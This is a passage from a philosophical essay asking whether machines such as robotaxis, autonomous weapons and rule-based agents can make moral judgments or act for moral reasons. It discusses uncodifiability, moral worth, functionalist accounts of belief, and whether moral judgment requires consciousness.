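This is a good reply to the claim that a complete code is impossible, though nobody has produced such a code. Critics of moral rules also tend to exaggerate what their opponents believe, since few defenders of rules hold that anyone could apply them without thinking. *Virtues and rules* calls complaints about "algorithmic" or "mechanical" ethics one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy.

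The first premise is therefore doubtful if it means that morality has no finite set of true principles. It is much easier to defend if it means only that people need judgment to apply whatever principles there are. Hooker accepts this claim, and Wittgenstein's example of the pupil illustrates it. The claim is enough for the argument as long as a machine cannot exercise that judgment.

### Does a machine only execute rules?

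Alan Turing considered a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He gave the example of a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, which does not cover a fault that makes both appear together. Turing accepted that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he argued that this did not rule out people being machines. Rules of conduct are instructions that a person can follow, whereas "laws of behaviour" describe how a body or a machine works. A brain may obey the laws of physics without containing a set of rules of conduct.

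The same distinction applies to a trained driving network. Its program multiplies sensor readings by a very large number of stored values, adds up the results and repeats the process through many layers. Someone with enough paper and time could do the calculations without exercising any judgment, so the program is an algorithm in the full sense. But none of its instructions refers to a cyclist, a line or a promise. If the network responds differently to a nervous cyclist than to a confident one, that is because training produced a particular pattern of stored values.

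The simple form of the uncodifiability argument fails because it uses "rule" in two senses. The first premise, that rules cannot capture moral judgment, is about moral rules such as "keep your distance from cyclists". The second, that machines only follow rules, is plausible only for the rules of a program, such as "multiply these two numbers". A machine that executes only rules of arithmetic could still behave in ways that no finite list of moral rules describes. Dreyfus mainly criticised software with hand-written facts and rules. He later treated neural networks as a different case, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do.

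A system called Delphi learned to predict people's moral verdicts without written moral rules. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) recount in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that its developers trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments from members of the public, and that its predictions were accurate but had systematic biases. However, predicting a verdict is different from reaching one, and the biases suggest that the network had absorbed some of the public's mistakes along with its good sense.

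A defender of the 2015 argument could reply that a network that learns still follows rules set by its developers. They choose the training data and the objective (the score that training is meant to improve), and these determine how the network behaves. On this view, a car that learned from recordings to cross the double line is still following its developers' rule, even though that rule is spread across thousands of hours of recorded driving.

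The data determine less than the reply implies. Like the pupil's series up to 1000, recordings of drivers passing cyclists are compatible with many ways of going on. If none of them shows a cyclist towing a small child in a trailer, two networks trained on the same recordings from different random starting values may respond differently to one. A decision can also be a judgment even if it has an outside cause. Parents, teachers and other drivers shaped how every human driver thinks about cyclists, and we don't say that human drivers are merely executing their upbringing.

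The point about objectives is stronger. If training rewards a network for matching human drivers, copying their impatience counts as success and is not penalised as a mistake. By contrast, a person who learned to drive among impatient people can come to think that they all crowd cyclists, and she can criticise the instructor who taught her to do it. So the claim that machines only execute moral rules still fails, but the reply does show that a network does not count as judging just because it lacks such rules.

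### Two machines between rule and judgment

Some researchers have built systems that use explicit moral rules without relying on people to write them all in advance. Michael and Susan Anderson's robot for medicine reminders, for example, developed from MedEthEx, a program they described in 2006. MedEthEx dealt with a single dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health worker has to either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

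The Andersons scored each option on much the same three duties that the robot later balanced: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would probably save his life, and the right answer was to accept his decision. In another, the patient refuses because of an irrational fear of medicines, and the right answer was to try again. The program searched for a principle that gave the right answer in every training case. It needed only four of the 18 possible cases to find one, and ethicists agreed with its answers to the other 14. Under this principle, which is close to the reminder robot's, the worker should challenge only refusals that aren't fully autonomous.

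MedEthEx was an early sign that a machine could derive a rule from particular judgments on its own. But the Andersons had decided which duties counted and how finely to score them, which left only 18 possible cases. If a patient refused a drug because her family couldn't afford it, the program would have to score her case on the same three duties, because it couldn't add a fourth.

In a more recent design, explicit rules can override one another. Dargasz (2025) built a simulated delivery agent this way in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, which develops an approach from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024). Both works take their logic from the philosopher John Horty. The agent uses default rules, which it ranks by priority. Each rule connects a fact to an obligation, but a stronger rule can override it. A rule is binding if the fact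 it mentions is true, its obligation is compatible with the others the agent has accepted, and no higher-priority rule that applies conflicts with it.

The agent has to take a package across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, that person may fall into the river, and anyone in the river will drown unless the agent pulls them out. Suppose it has learned two rules:

- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.
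- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

One person is now drowning, and another is standing on the bridge in the agent's way. The agent works out which moves would satisfy each rule. A network trained for rescues recommends only one move, a step down onto the bridge, and the safety filter for the rule against pushing blocks only that move. No move satisfies both rules, so the agent records as a fact that it cannot meet both obligations.

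If the rules have no order of priority, the agent can consistently accept either one and drop the other, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks the rule against pushing. The filter blocks the step onto the bridge, and the agent chooses the best remaining move for its delivery. It goes left, towards the delivery point, and leaves the person in the water.

A "moral judge" then corrects the agent. The judge could be a human, but Dargasz used a program to simulate one. It returns the obligation the agent should have met (to rescue) and the reason for it (someone was in the water). The agent already has a rule linking the two, so it only needs to rank rescuing above not pushing. When the same situation comes up again, the agent cannot satisfy both rules, so the higher-ranked one overrides the rule against pushing. The only obligation left is to rescue, and the agent steps onto the bridge.

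This comes closer to judgment than a fixed list of rules does. The agent's obligation follows from stated considerations and changes when they change, and anyone can see which rule took priority. The particular lesson is more questionable. Dargasz calls pushing one person off a bridge to save another arguably sound, but many people would call it monstrous. Dargasz also recognises that intuitions depend on how likely the push is, how badly it would hurt the person, and whether the agent could wait and still make the rescue. The agent's fixed order of priorities doesn't account for these factors. In one version of Horty's logic, reasons determine the priorities case by case, but the agent doesn't use it.

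The agent also depends on others to pick out the facts. The simulation gives it labels for whether someone is in the water or on the bridge. If the person in the water were a diver at work, the agent would try to rescue her unless someone had provided a separate label for divers.

Jahn, Dargasz and colleagues have since applied the approach to an imagined AI therapist. They think nobody could write an exhaustive set of rules for therapy, so they have an adviser correct the system case by case and give a reason each time. In effect, they accept McDowell's point and respond with a set of rules that is never finished. They treat the system *as if* it were a moral agent without claiming that it is one.

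Their paper also identifies a problem that an order of priority cannot solve. Moral rules concern kinds of action, such as respecting someone's privacy, whereas a machine carries out small operations, such as producing the next word or turning a car's wheels by three degrees. However good the rules are, some part of the system has to determine whether the words respect the patient's privacy or whether the turn crowds the cyclist.

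### Situations nobody scripted

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis, now in 15 US cities, keep encountering situations "they have no script to handle". "Script" is a loose term here, because trained networks largely control the cars. For a network, the closest thing to having no script is encountering a scene unlike anything in its training.

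On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times, reports that robotaxis blocked junctions as the crowd tried to leave, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. The industry calls such situations "edge cases", meaning they are too unusual for anyone to have programmed the car to handle them. But a federal regulator wrote in July that "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

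A crash on 8 May bears more directly on how a car follows rules. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car blog's account of Waymo's recall filing, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a robotaxi stopped when one of them signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

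The car had obeyed the signal while the officer was visible. A human driver would normally assume that the instruction still held after a truck hid the officer. An engineer could add a rule that an officer's signal remains in force until the officer changes it, but the car would then wait indefinitely if the officer went home. A time limit would prevent that, but somebody would have to decide how long it should be at a busy junction and at a quiet one. Each addition would help but still leave something for the driver to work out.

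Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish empirical mistakes about the facts from moral mistakes about what the facts call for and practical mistakes in carrying out a sound decision. The May crash looks like an empirical mistake, because the car seems to have failed to register whether the officer's instruction was still in force. Waymo's errors on freeways were probably empirical too. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company's cars entered closed lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then updated the software, but within days three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. The company recalled the system on 19 November over closed lanes and, separately, over junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

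Automated vehicles can also fail in foreseeable situations. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* describes robotaxis in Texas passing the stop signs on school buses as children got off. The cars broke an explicit rule that every driver learns and that rarely needs interpretation.

The incidents are therefore weak evidence for the uncodifiability argument. They show that rules and training fall behind events, but not that this is inevitable. Cars that cope with an odd situation also rarely make the news. Waymo says its cars cause 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, a vehicle can conform to the most important rules better than people do and still be worse than a new driver at understanding an officer's raised hand.

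### The marks of judgment

These incidents most often test the ability to handle exceptions. A driver who understands why a double line is there can recognise an exception that nobody has told her about, so this ability takes more than a list of exceptions. The line protects people coming the other way, so she has less reason to stay behind the cyclist when she can see a long, empty road ahead than when she is approaching a blind bend.

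Judgment also involves weighing considerations against each other, though McDowell thinks this is the wrong picture of how a good person thinks. In his view, a consideration that would normally count can, in some situations, give no reason at all. Suppose a driver is taking a passenger to a meeting and is about to overtake when a child steps off the kerb. A decent driver doesn't weigh the meeting against the child's safety, because for the moment the meeting isn't a reason to overtake. A planner that scores each path by adding up risk and delay always gives the meeting some weight, whereas one that discards dangerous paths before it considers delay behaves more as McDowell describes. Anyone looking for judgment in a machine should therefore look for the ability to tell when to weigh a consideration and when to disregard it.

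People must notice the relevant facts before they can weigh them. A driver may see that a cyclist keeps glancing back, or that her bag has slipped towards the spokes, without having learned to look for either. This is hard for machines because a system that works from a fixed list of facts can reason correctly about everything on the list and still miss something important that isn't on it. End-to-end models have no such list, so they might pick up the glance, but they might equally pick up something irrelevant that happened to coincide with overtaking in their training recordings.

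Finally, a person with good judgment can revise a rule. Waymo's engineers did this for their cars after the May crash, and the simulated judge did it for Dargasz's agent, which changed its priorities without finding fault with them itself. A driver who has always refused to cross a double line might see how uneasy the cyclist is and conclude that her rule was too strict. She would then be willing to cross for other anxious cyclists too, but not just because she was late. If she crossed only because she was tired of waiting, she would have broken her rule without revising it.

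## Can a machine act for moral reasons?

Two drivers cross the double line to overtake a slow cyclist, and both leave her the same generous gap. One has seen her glance back and wants to stop crowding her, while the other wants to get to lunch. The cyclist benefits equally from both, but only the first driver acts for a reason that makes overtaking right, so only that driver's action earns the credit philosophers call moral worth. An automated vehicle could pass the cyclist just as smoothly, but its driving alone wouldn't show whether it resembled the first driver, the second or neither.

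### Moral worth

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes an example from the philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. Someone who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, while someone who gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous acts spitefully.

Nomy Arpaly developed an influential account of this difference in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Semler (2025) explains in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that Arpaly wants to know why the same action can earn different people different amounts of praise. Her answer is that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the more deeply they care about those reasons. They don't have to recognise the reasons as moral ones. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while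 believing, as he has been taught, that this is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck still deserves credit, because he has come to see Jim as a person and helps him for that reason.

Julia Markovits defended a similar view in 2010. She holds that an action has moral worth if the person's motivating reasons for doing it match the reasons that justify it. She considers a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to rescue strangers, but who would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him at the same moment. In her view, he still deserves full credit for the rescue because he acted for the strangers' sake.

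On these accounts, Huck can act for moral reasons even though he has no moral theory and would probably lose an argument about slavery. So if a car fails to act for moral reasons, it isn't simply because it has no theory or can't explain itself.

### The argument from right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use moral worth in their second argument against autonomous weapons. This time they suppose that the weapons decide as well as people do. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

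1. Whoever decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes certain attitudes, such as beliefs and desires.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So something is morally amiss whenever a machine decides such matters, however good its decisions are.

The first premise comes from just war theory, the principles for when and how people may fight. Traditionally, those who take a country to war must do so with the right intention, such as protecting innocent people. According to Dombrovszki, Purves and his co-authors extend this requirement to each soldier's acts on the battlefield, citing Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro in support. They think an act needs a good intention to be right, though a good intention alone isn't enough.

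Two invented soldiers are meant to make this persuasive. The first is a racist who has always longed to kill members of a certain ethnic group. He enlists when that group's country invades his, which gives his country a just cause for war. He kills many enemy soldiers, but never attacks a civilian or uses more force than the rules allow. The second is a sociopath, "completely unmoved by the harm he causes to other people". He takes no pleasure in killing and enlists perhaps because he loves following orders. He too obeys all the rules of war, and his indifference makes him very effective.

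Purves, Jenkins and Strawser expect readers to object to sending either man into battle. The racist kills for a terrible reason, whereas the sociopath never takes anyone's suffering as a reason for or against anything. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, so anyone who objects to deploying him should also object to deploying the weapon. They acknowledge that some sociopaths already get into armies because recruiters can't always screen them out. But foreseeing that a few will get in is different from having a policy of sending large numbers to fight.

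The second and third premises depend on what it takes to act for a reason. On a view associated with Donald Davidson, a driver overtakes a cyclist for a reason if she wants to spare the cyclist discomfort, believes that overtaking will do this, and pulls out because of that desire and belief. For T. M. Scanlon, taking something as a reason means having a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of acting. On Mark Schroeder's account, a consideration strikes a person as salient, and she finds herself thinking about it when she thinks about the action. Purves and his co-authors hold that AI can't have any of these attitudes. They attribute to Robert Sparrow, an earlier critic of autonomous weapons, the assumption that such machines will have beliefs and desires in at least some loose sense, and they reject it.

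An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. A landmine that could tell soldiers from children would be a great improvement, but Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that, on this argument, it would face a moral objection that the ordinary kind doesn't, because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons. They think the gain in safety for civilians could outweigh this objection.

But if the landmine has no attitudes, it's unclear how it could choose anyone. We might say that it merely sorts people, as a sieve sorts gravel, and that the reasons that matter are those of whoever buried it. Purves and his co-authors notice a similar difficulty with driverless cars. Asking what a car should do may seem as confused as asking what an avalanche should do, and they suggest that it might be more precise to ask what the car's programmers should have designed it to do. They keep the simpler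 wording, which is harmless in most contexts, but their argument requires the machine to be enough of an agent to make decisions but not to have reasons.

### Does a right act need a right motive?

John Stuart Mill thought that someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing even if he only hopes for a reward. On this view, the motive affects what we think of the rescuer but not whether he should have jumped in. Michael Slote disagrees, and holds that an act is right only if it comes from a virtuous motive. But if the cyclist would be better off with the car past her, the hungry driver surely should pass her, even if his motive isn't virtuous.

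The first premise is therefore doubtful as a claim about right action in general. It is more plausible for killing, and the two soldiers do make many readers uneasy. Part of that unease, however, may come from doubts about the sociopath's reliability, which the example was supposed to exclude. We are told that he will always obey the rules, but it's hard to believe this of a real person who doesn't care whether others suffer, and we may be imagining what he'll do when his orders change. We also see indifference as a defect in a person because people normally care about one another, but we don't see it as a defect in a bridge.

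Another explanation is that using the machine wrongs its target. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings. A machine can't understand the value of a human life, so a commander who uses one to kill enemy soldiers disrespects them. This explanation doesn't depend on the claim that every right act needs a right motive. It is also harder to apply to roads, because a cyclist hasn't given anyone permission to attack her.

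Dombrovszki questions whether individual soldiers need the right intention even in war. Commanders bear much of the responsibility for what soldiers do under orders, so it may be enough for the commanders to have good reasons. He adds that militaries want a weapon that follows directions without moral feeling, so its resemblance to the sociopath is deliberate. This second point explains why armies might build such weapons, but it doesn't rebut the view that they shouldn't.

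Even if motives matter, they must be weighed against results. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) compares a human soldier who has sound moral judgment but picks the wrong target 20% of the time to a machine that has no moral reasons and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. In 100 attacks, the machine would make 15 fewer mistakes. It would be hard to justify the soldier's 15 extra mistakes to the victims' families by saying that he had better motives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can accept this because they don't treat their objection as decisive.

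The comparison between human and machine motives is also less one-sided than the argument implies. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers probably, but not certainly, act for the right reason, and argues that deploying weapons that can't act for the wrong one is morally better. Human drivers include the considerate one and the hungry one, but also some who pass cyclists closely because they're angry with them. A car that can't treat a cyclist's unease as a reason also can't get angry at her for riding slowly.

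### Weapons and cars

Automated vehicles may also have to make decisions that cost lives, so the argument seems to apply to them. Dombrovszki reports two replies from Purves and his co-authors. The first is that people build cars for peaceful purposes. The second is that a car makes lethal decisions only rarely, whereas an autonomous weapon would make them continually as part of its function. Purves and his co-authors aren't especially worried if these replies fail. They think that any AI should meet a high standard before people let it make morally serious decisions, and that perhaps no autonomous system could.

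The difference in purpose seems real, because a weapon is meant to kill its target and a car that kills someone has failed. Many philosophers think harm is harder to justify when someone aims at it than when they merely foresee it as a side effect. Dombrovszki replies that in a just war people deploy weapons to protect civilians and restore peace sooner. This is true, but the weapon still serves those aims by killing people, whereas harming people does nothing to help a car transport its passengers.

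Dombrovszki also thinks the difference in frequency is smaller than it looks. Enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, he argues, so a fair comparison would count only accidental killings of civilians. But the soldier cases concern the killing of legitimate targets, and if Purves and his co-authors are right, the wrong reasons taint those killings too. A better objection to the claim about frequency is that a car's everyday decisions about risk, repeated across a fleet, determine how many people get hurt, even if the car almost never chooses between lives.

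The objection to letting a machine decide without moral reasons is therefore weaker for cars than for weapons, but this does not affect whether the machine has such reasons. If machines lack the attitudes needed to act for moral reasons, an automated vehicle makes no moral judgment about the cyclist, even when only her comfort is at stake.

### Beliefs and desires as jobs

Many philosophers characterise beliefs and desires by what they do. On this view, a machine could have them if some part of it played the same role. Semler imagines a team building a robot without consciousness and considers whether it could act intentionally. He gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. She may never consciously think about this, but the belief leads her to take her passport when she travels to Zurich.

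On one theory, a belief is an internal representation of how things are. Another attributes beliefs to anything whose behaviour fits the right pattern. Functionalists say that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes, including other mental states. The Humean account similarly defines desire as the state that combines with belief to produce action. In another of Semler's examples, Thea's desire for a marker leads her to fetch one because she believes she can write on the whiteboard with it. An intention can likewise consist of having a plan and working out how to carry it out.

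Some theories define desire by pleasure instead. Semler objects that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the same thing as the wanting, since causes are distinct from their effects.

The planner with invented penalties can show what a functional account would require of a car. Its last version added 0.05 for each second behind the cyclist, supposedly for her discomfort, but it doesn't represent her discomfort. It would add the same amount for a cyclist who was glad to have a car shielding her from the traffic behind.

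Suppose engineers improve it. A new perception program watches the cyclist's head and posture and scores her unease from 0 to 1, and the planner multiplies the 0.05 by that score. Overtaking still costs 8. Following for 24 seconds costs 7.7, plus up to 1.2 for unease:

| Unease score | Cost of following | Cost of overtaking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calm) | 7.7 | 8 | Follow |
| 0.25 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
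| 1 (very nervous) | 8.9 | 8 | Overtake |

The car now passes nervous cyclists and stays behind calm ones. A very loose functional account implies that when the car passes a cyclist, it believes she is nervous and wants her to be at ease. That account seems too loose, because it also implies that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it to be warm.

In a person, a belief has far more effects than this. A driver who thinks the cyclist is nervous will also give her more room when passing, avoid sounding the horn and expect her to wobble. The improved planner uses the unease score for only one purpose. If an engineer put a tyre-pressure reading in the same place in the formula, the planner would do the same arithmetic.

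Semler describes a related requirement for having concepts, called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A car that can register an uneasy cyclist but not an uneasy pedestrian doesn't have the concept of unease. A language model can at least write about uneasy pedestrians, horses and bus drivers. Semler isn't committed to the view that existing AI systems have concepts, and thinks moral concepts probably require more, including the ability to distinguish moral norms from mere conventions.

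Some philosophers think no amount of the right activity would be enough for a machine to act for moral reasons. In John Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following instructions for manipulating the symbols. His answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, just as no single brain cell understands English. Neither side has persuaded the other, and part of their disagreement is about consciousness.

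Purves, Jenkins and Strawser present their objection as one that better technology can't overcome. But they had in mind narrow weapons systems that couldn't play chess or hold a conversation, and the claim that machines have no attitudes is much more plausible for those systems than for every possible machine. Philosophical Disquisitions raises the possibility of a computer that copies a human brain. If beliefs and desires are defined by their function, a complete copy would have them. No car contains anything like that, but the third premise is about what a machine could have, and it remains unproven.

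### Responding to reasons

Someone can have the right beliefs and desires and still not act on them, so theories of responsibility divide reasons-responsiveness into smaller abilities. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish recognising reasons from being able to act on them. To be reasons-responsive on the road, a driver has to notice a moral consideration, treat it as a reason, and decide differently when it changes.

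Someone may notice a consideration without treating it as a reason. Purves and his co-authors assume that psychopaths can't appreciate moral reasons, but they acknowledge evidence that psychopaths know what is wrong and don't care. Similarly, a car's perception software could detect that a cyclist keeps looking back, but the car's planner might not use that information.

A consideration can also affect a decision without being treated as a reason. Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't let go for a reason. Something similar could happen in a car. When the cyclist turns her head, her outline changes, the tracking software's prediction of her path becomes less certain, and the car drops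 back. This looks considerate, but if engineers improve the tracking, the car will go back to crowding her.

The third part is Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a person's recognition of reasons follow an understandable pattern, so a single change of behaviour isn't enough. A driver who dropped back for a cyclist who had looked round twice, but not for one who had looked round three times, wouldn't fit any pattern that made sense of her unease. The sociopathic soldier is a harder case because his behaviour fits an understandable pattern perfectly. He stops firing when an enemy surrenders and starts again when the surrender turns out to be a trick, but he does so because the rules require it. Tests can measure how an AI model's choices change with a moral consideration, but a model could pass many of them by following rules as the soldier does.

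A driver can learn from blame that she missed a reason to act differently. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to interpret blame and respond appropriately, since they will certainly make mistakes. If a cyclist shouts at an automated car that has come too close, leaving more room for the next cyclist, even one who doesn't shout, would be a better response than simply backing away from loud noises.

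### Moral understanding

Alison Hills set out a more demanding standard in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to wonder whether it is wrong. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is. Eleanor believes her friend and may even know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

Hills describes moral understanding as six abilities, which a person can have to varying degrees. Someone who understands why an action is right or wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out the verdict from the reasons, both in the original case and in a similar one. She can also work out the reasons from the verdict in both cases.

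The table applies both lists to the cyclist's unease. The planner is the version that only counts seconds. The end-to-end model produces driving actions and no text, and the vision-language model receives camera images and a question about what the car should do. "Unknown" means the design alone doesn't show whether an item is met. "Met in words" means the model can produce suitable text, regardless of what produces it.

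| Ability | Cost-function planner | End-to-end model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the unease | Unmet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Treats it as a reason | Unmet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Decides differently when it changes | Unmet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Follows an explanation | Unmet | Unmet | Met in words |
| Gives an explanation | Unmet | Unmet | Met in words |
| Gets from reasons to verdict | Partly met | Unknown | Met in words |
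| Does so in a similar case | Unmet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gets from verdict to reasons | Unmet | Unmet | Met in words |
| Does so in a similar case | Unmet | Unmet | Unknown |

One entry says "partly met" because the planner does reach a decision from its listed costs. But if it came up behind a nervous horse rider, it would have no cost for her discomfort until an engineer added one. An engineer can print the costs and see which one determined the decision, but then the engineer is explaining it, not the planner. Adding the unease score would change the first and third entries to "met", at least for cyclists. The second would then depend on whether one accepts the loose functional account under which thermostats also have beliefs.

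The vision-language model's results in similar cases are unknown because its training text contains many moral explanations. It may have learned that people condemn drivers who crowd cyclists, much as Eleanor learned that eating meat is wrong. Someone would need to test it on cases unlike any in that text to find out whether it can do more than repeat it.

Huck Finn would also do badly on much of Hills's list, since he can't explain why helping Jim is right and believes it's wrong. On Arpaly's account he still acts for a moral reason, because he is moved by Jim's being a person. A vision-language model in a car might have the opposite problem. It could write a sensitive paragraph about the cyclist's nerves, but if the car would have overtaken her at the same moment without that paragraph, her nerves were not the car's reason for overtaking.

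## Does moral judgment require consciousness?

Suppose engineers build a car whose written reasons actually determine how it moves. It overtakes a cyclist because she is nervous, and would have stayed behind her if she had been calm. Many philosophers would still deny that the car had made a moral judgment, because it feels nothing.

Those who say moral judgment requires consciousness mean phenomenal consciousness, which is having experiences that feel like something to the one who has them, such as the pain of touching a hot stove. Philosophers distinguish it from access consciousness, which requires only that information be available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. Jen Semler considers access consciousness clearly necessary for moral agency, and few people dispute this. They disagree about whether experience is also necessary, particularly sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure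 and pain.

Most of the arguments concern moral agency, which includes responsibility, so not all of them bear equally on judgment.

### Why feeling might be necessary

Himma's *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* sets out the standard account, on which a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasping basic principles such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to deserve it. It also involves seeing which facts make a principle relevant and applying the principle correctly in clear cases. For example, someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head has to see that the rule against killing is relevant.

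Himma thinks all of this presupposes consciousness, although none of it mentions consciousness. According to Semler, Himma holds that only a conscious being can deliberate or understand. He also argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

The point about shame is a good reason to connect consciousness with accountability, but a weaker reason to connect it with judgment. A driver who had lost the capacity for shame after a brain injury might not be an appropriate person to blame, but she could still work out that she ought to give the cyclist more room.

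In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) tries to explain why a being without feelings couldn't act for moral reasons. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend but would feel no satisfaction or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are already a little like moral zombies, since they duplicate what people do in some tasks without feeling anything.

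Véliz imagines a woman asking a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave. She makes a similar point about a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She argues that the strain in the person's arms isn't a reason for the robot, because it is only following an instruction and has no idea what aching arms feel like and no desire to relieve them.

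These examples rest on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. A driver who thinks about squeezing past a cyclist imagines the cyclist falling and flinches, and the flinch holds her back. Véliz calls this kind of imagining an "internal moral lab". Without it, she says, values are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. The invented planner that added 0.05 for each second behind the cyclist fits that description. She concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are one category, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience.

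Véliz also raises a more practical worry. A programmer who wants a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but vaccinating a child makes the child cry. An exception for vaccinations would leave other cases uncovered, which is the uncodifiability argument again. As Semler says of a similar argument by Purves and his co-authors, the problem of codifying morality concerns how people program machines, not consciousness.

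Some of Véliz's claims about algorithms have also aged. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. People now give language models reasons in ordinary words and often get a different answer, though the change doesn't show whether the reason persuaded the model or was just another input. Véliz adds that a self-driving car can't wake up wanting a day in the countryside and refuse to take its owner to work. But a bus driver on a fixed route doesn't choose her destination either, and she still judges how much room to leave a cyclist. (She could, admittedly, resign.)

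Another argument concerns the meaning of "wrong". According to Semler, Raffaele Rodogno held in 2016 that people can use the concept correctly only if they have a mastery of when certain emotions are warranted. He compared moral concepts to colours. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches could sort red objects from green ones and draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw. But she wouldn't grasp why some colours seem calm or cheerful, because that depends on how they look. By the same reasoning, a car that had never felt indignation could label a close pass as wrong without fully understanding what "wrong" means. *The heart of an AI* likewise holds that AI can't make appropriate moral judgments because it lacks moral emotions such as sympathy, though it limits the claim to AI "at the moment".

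### A judgment needs someone to make it

Robert Sparrow's objection would remain even if a machine had some experiences. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he describes Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam follows the advice of a phone app that very accurately reproduces what a panel of ethicists would recommend, and he sleeps well that night.

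Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow. Yet nobody would think badly of Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, or of Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide what to do about a strange noise in his engine. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow says the difference is that moral problems are personal. Anyone competent could do Brian's calculation for him, but Adam's decision is his own, and if he comes to think it was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he did, not for the app's reasoning.

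Sparrow also thinks the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. Someone who has had to make this decision about her own father may have something to say to Adam, even though the same words would be banal on a tea towel. Her life gives the words weight, and her face and voice help show that she means them. Sparrow argues that because a machine has no such life or face, we can't distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and neither word applies. He also argues that a machine can't face a decision as its own, because we can't make sense of guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it. He struggles to imagine that this will ever change.

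His account of advice fits Adam's situation well, but a person can make moral judgments without having moral authority. An 18-year-old who passed her driving test last week has little moral authority, but she can still judge that the cyclist needs more room. Many decisions on the road are also less personal than Adam's. If a passenger says "she's frightened, hang back", the driver can take the advice without being shallow, much as Charles trusts his mechanic.

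Sparrow would reply that the driver still can't hand over responsibility, because the remorse will be hers if she knocks the cyclist down. That seems right, and it explains why he thinks the people who design or use driverless cars do all the ethics involved. But it doesn't show that remorse has to be possible for someone to make a moral judgment. Someone who dies a moment after making a decision has still made it, despite having no chance to regret it. Sparrow can say that this person was still the kind of being that can feel remorse, but that brings his argument back closer to Véliz's claim that a moral decision has to matter to whoever makes it.

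### Semler's case for judgment without experience

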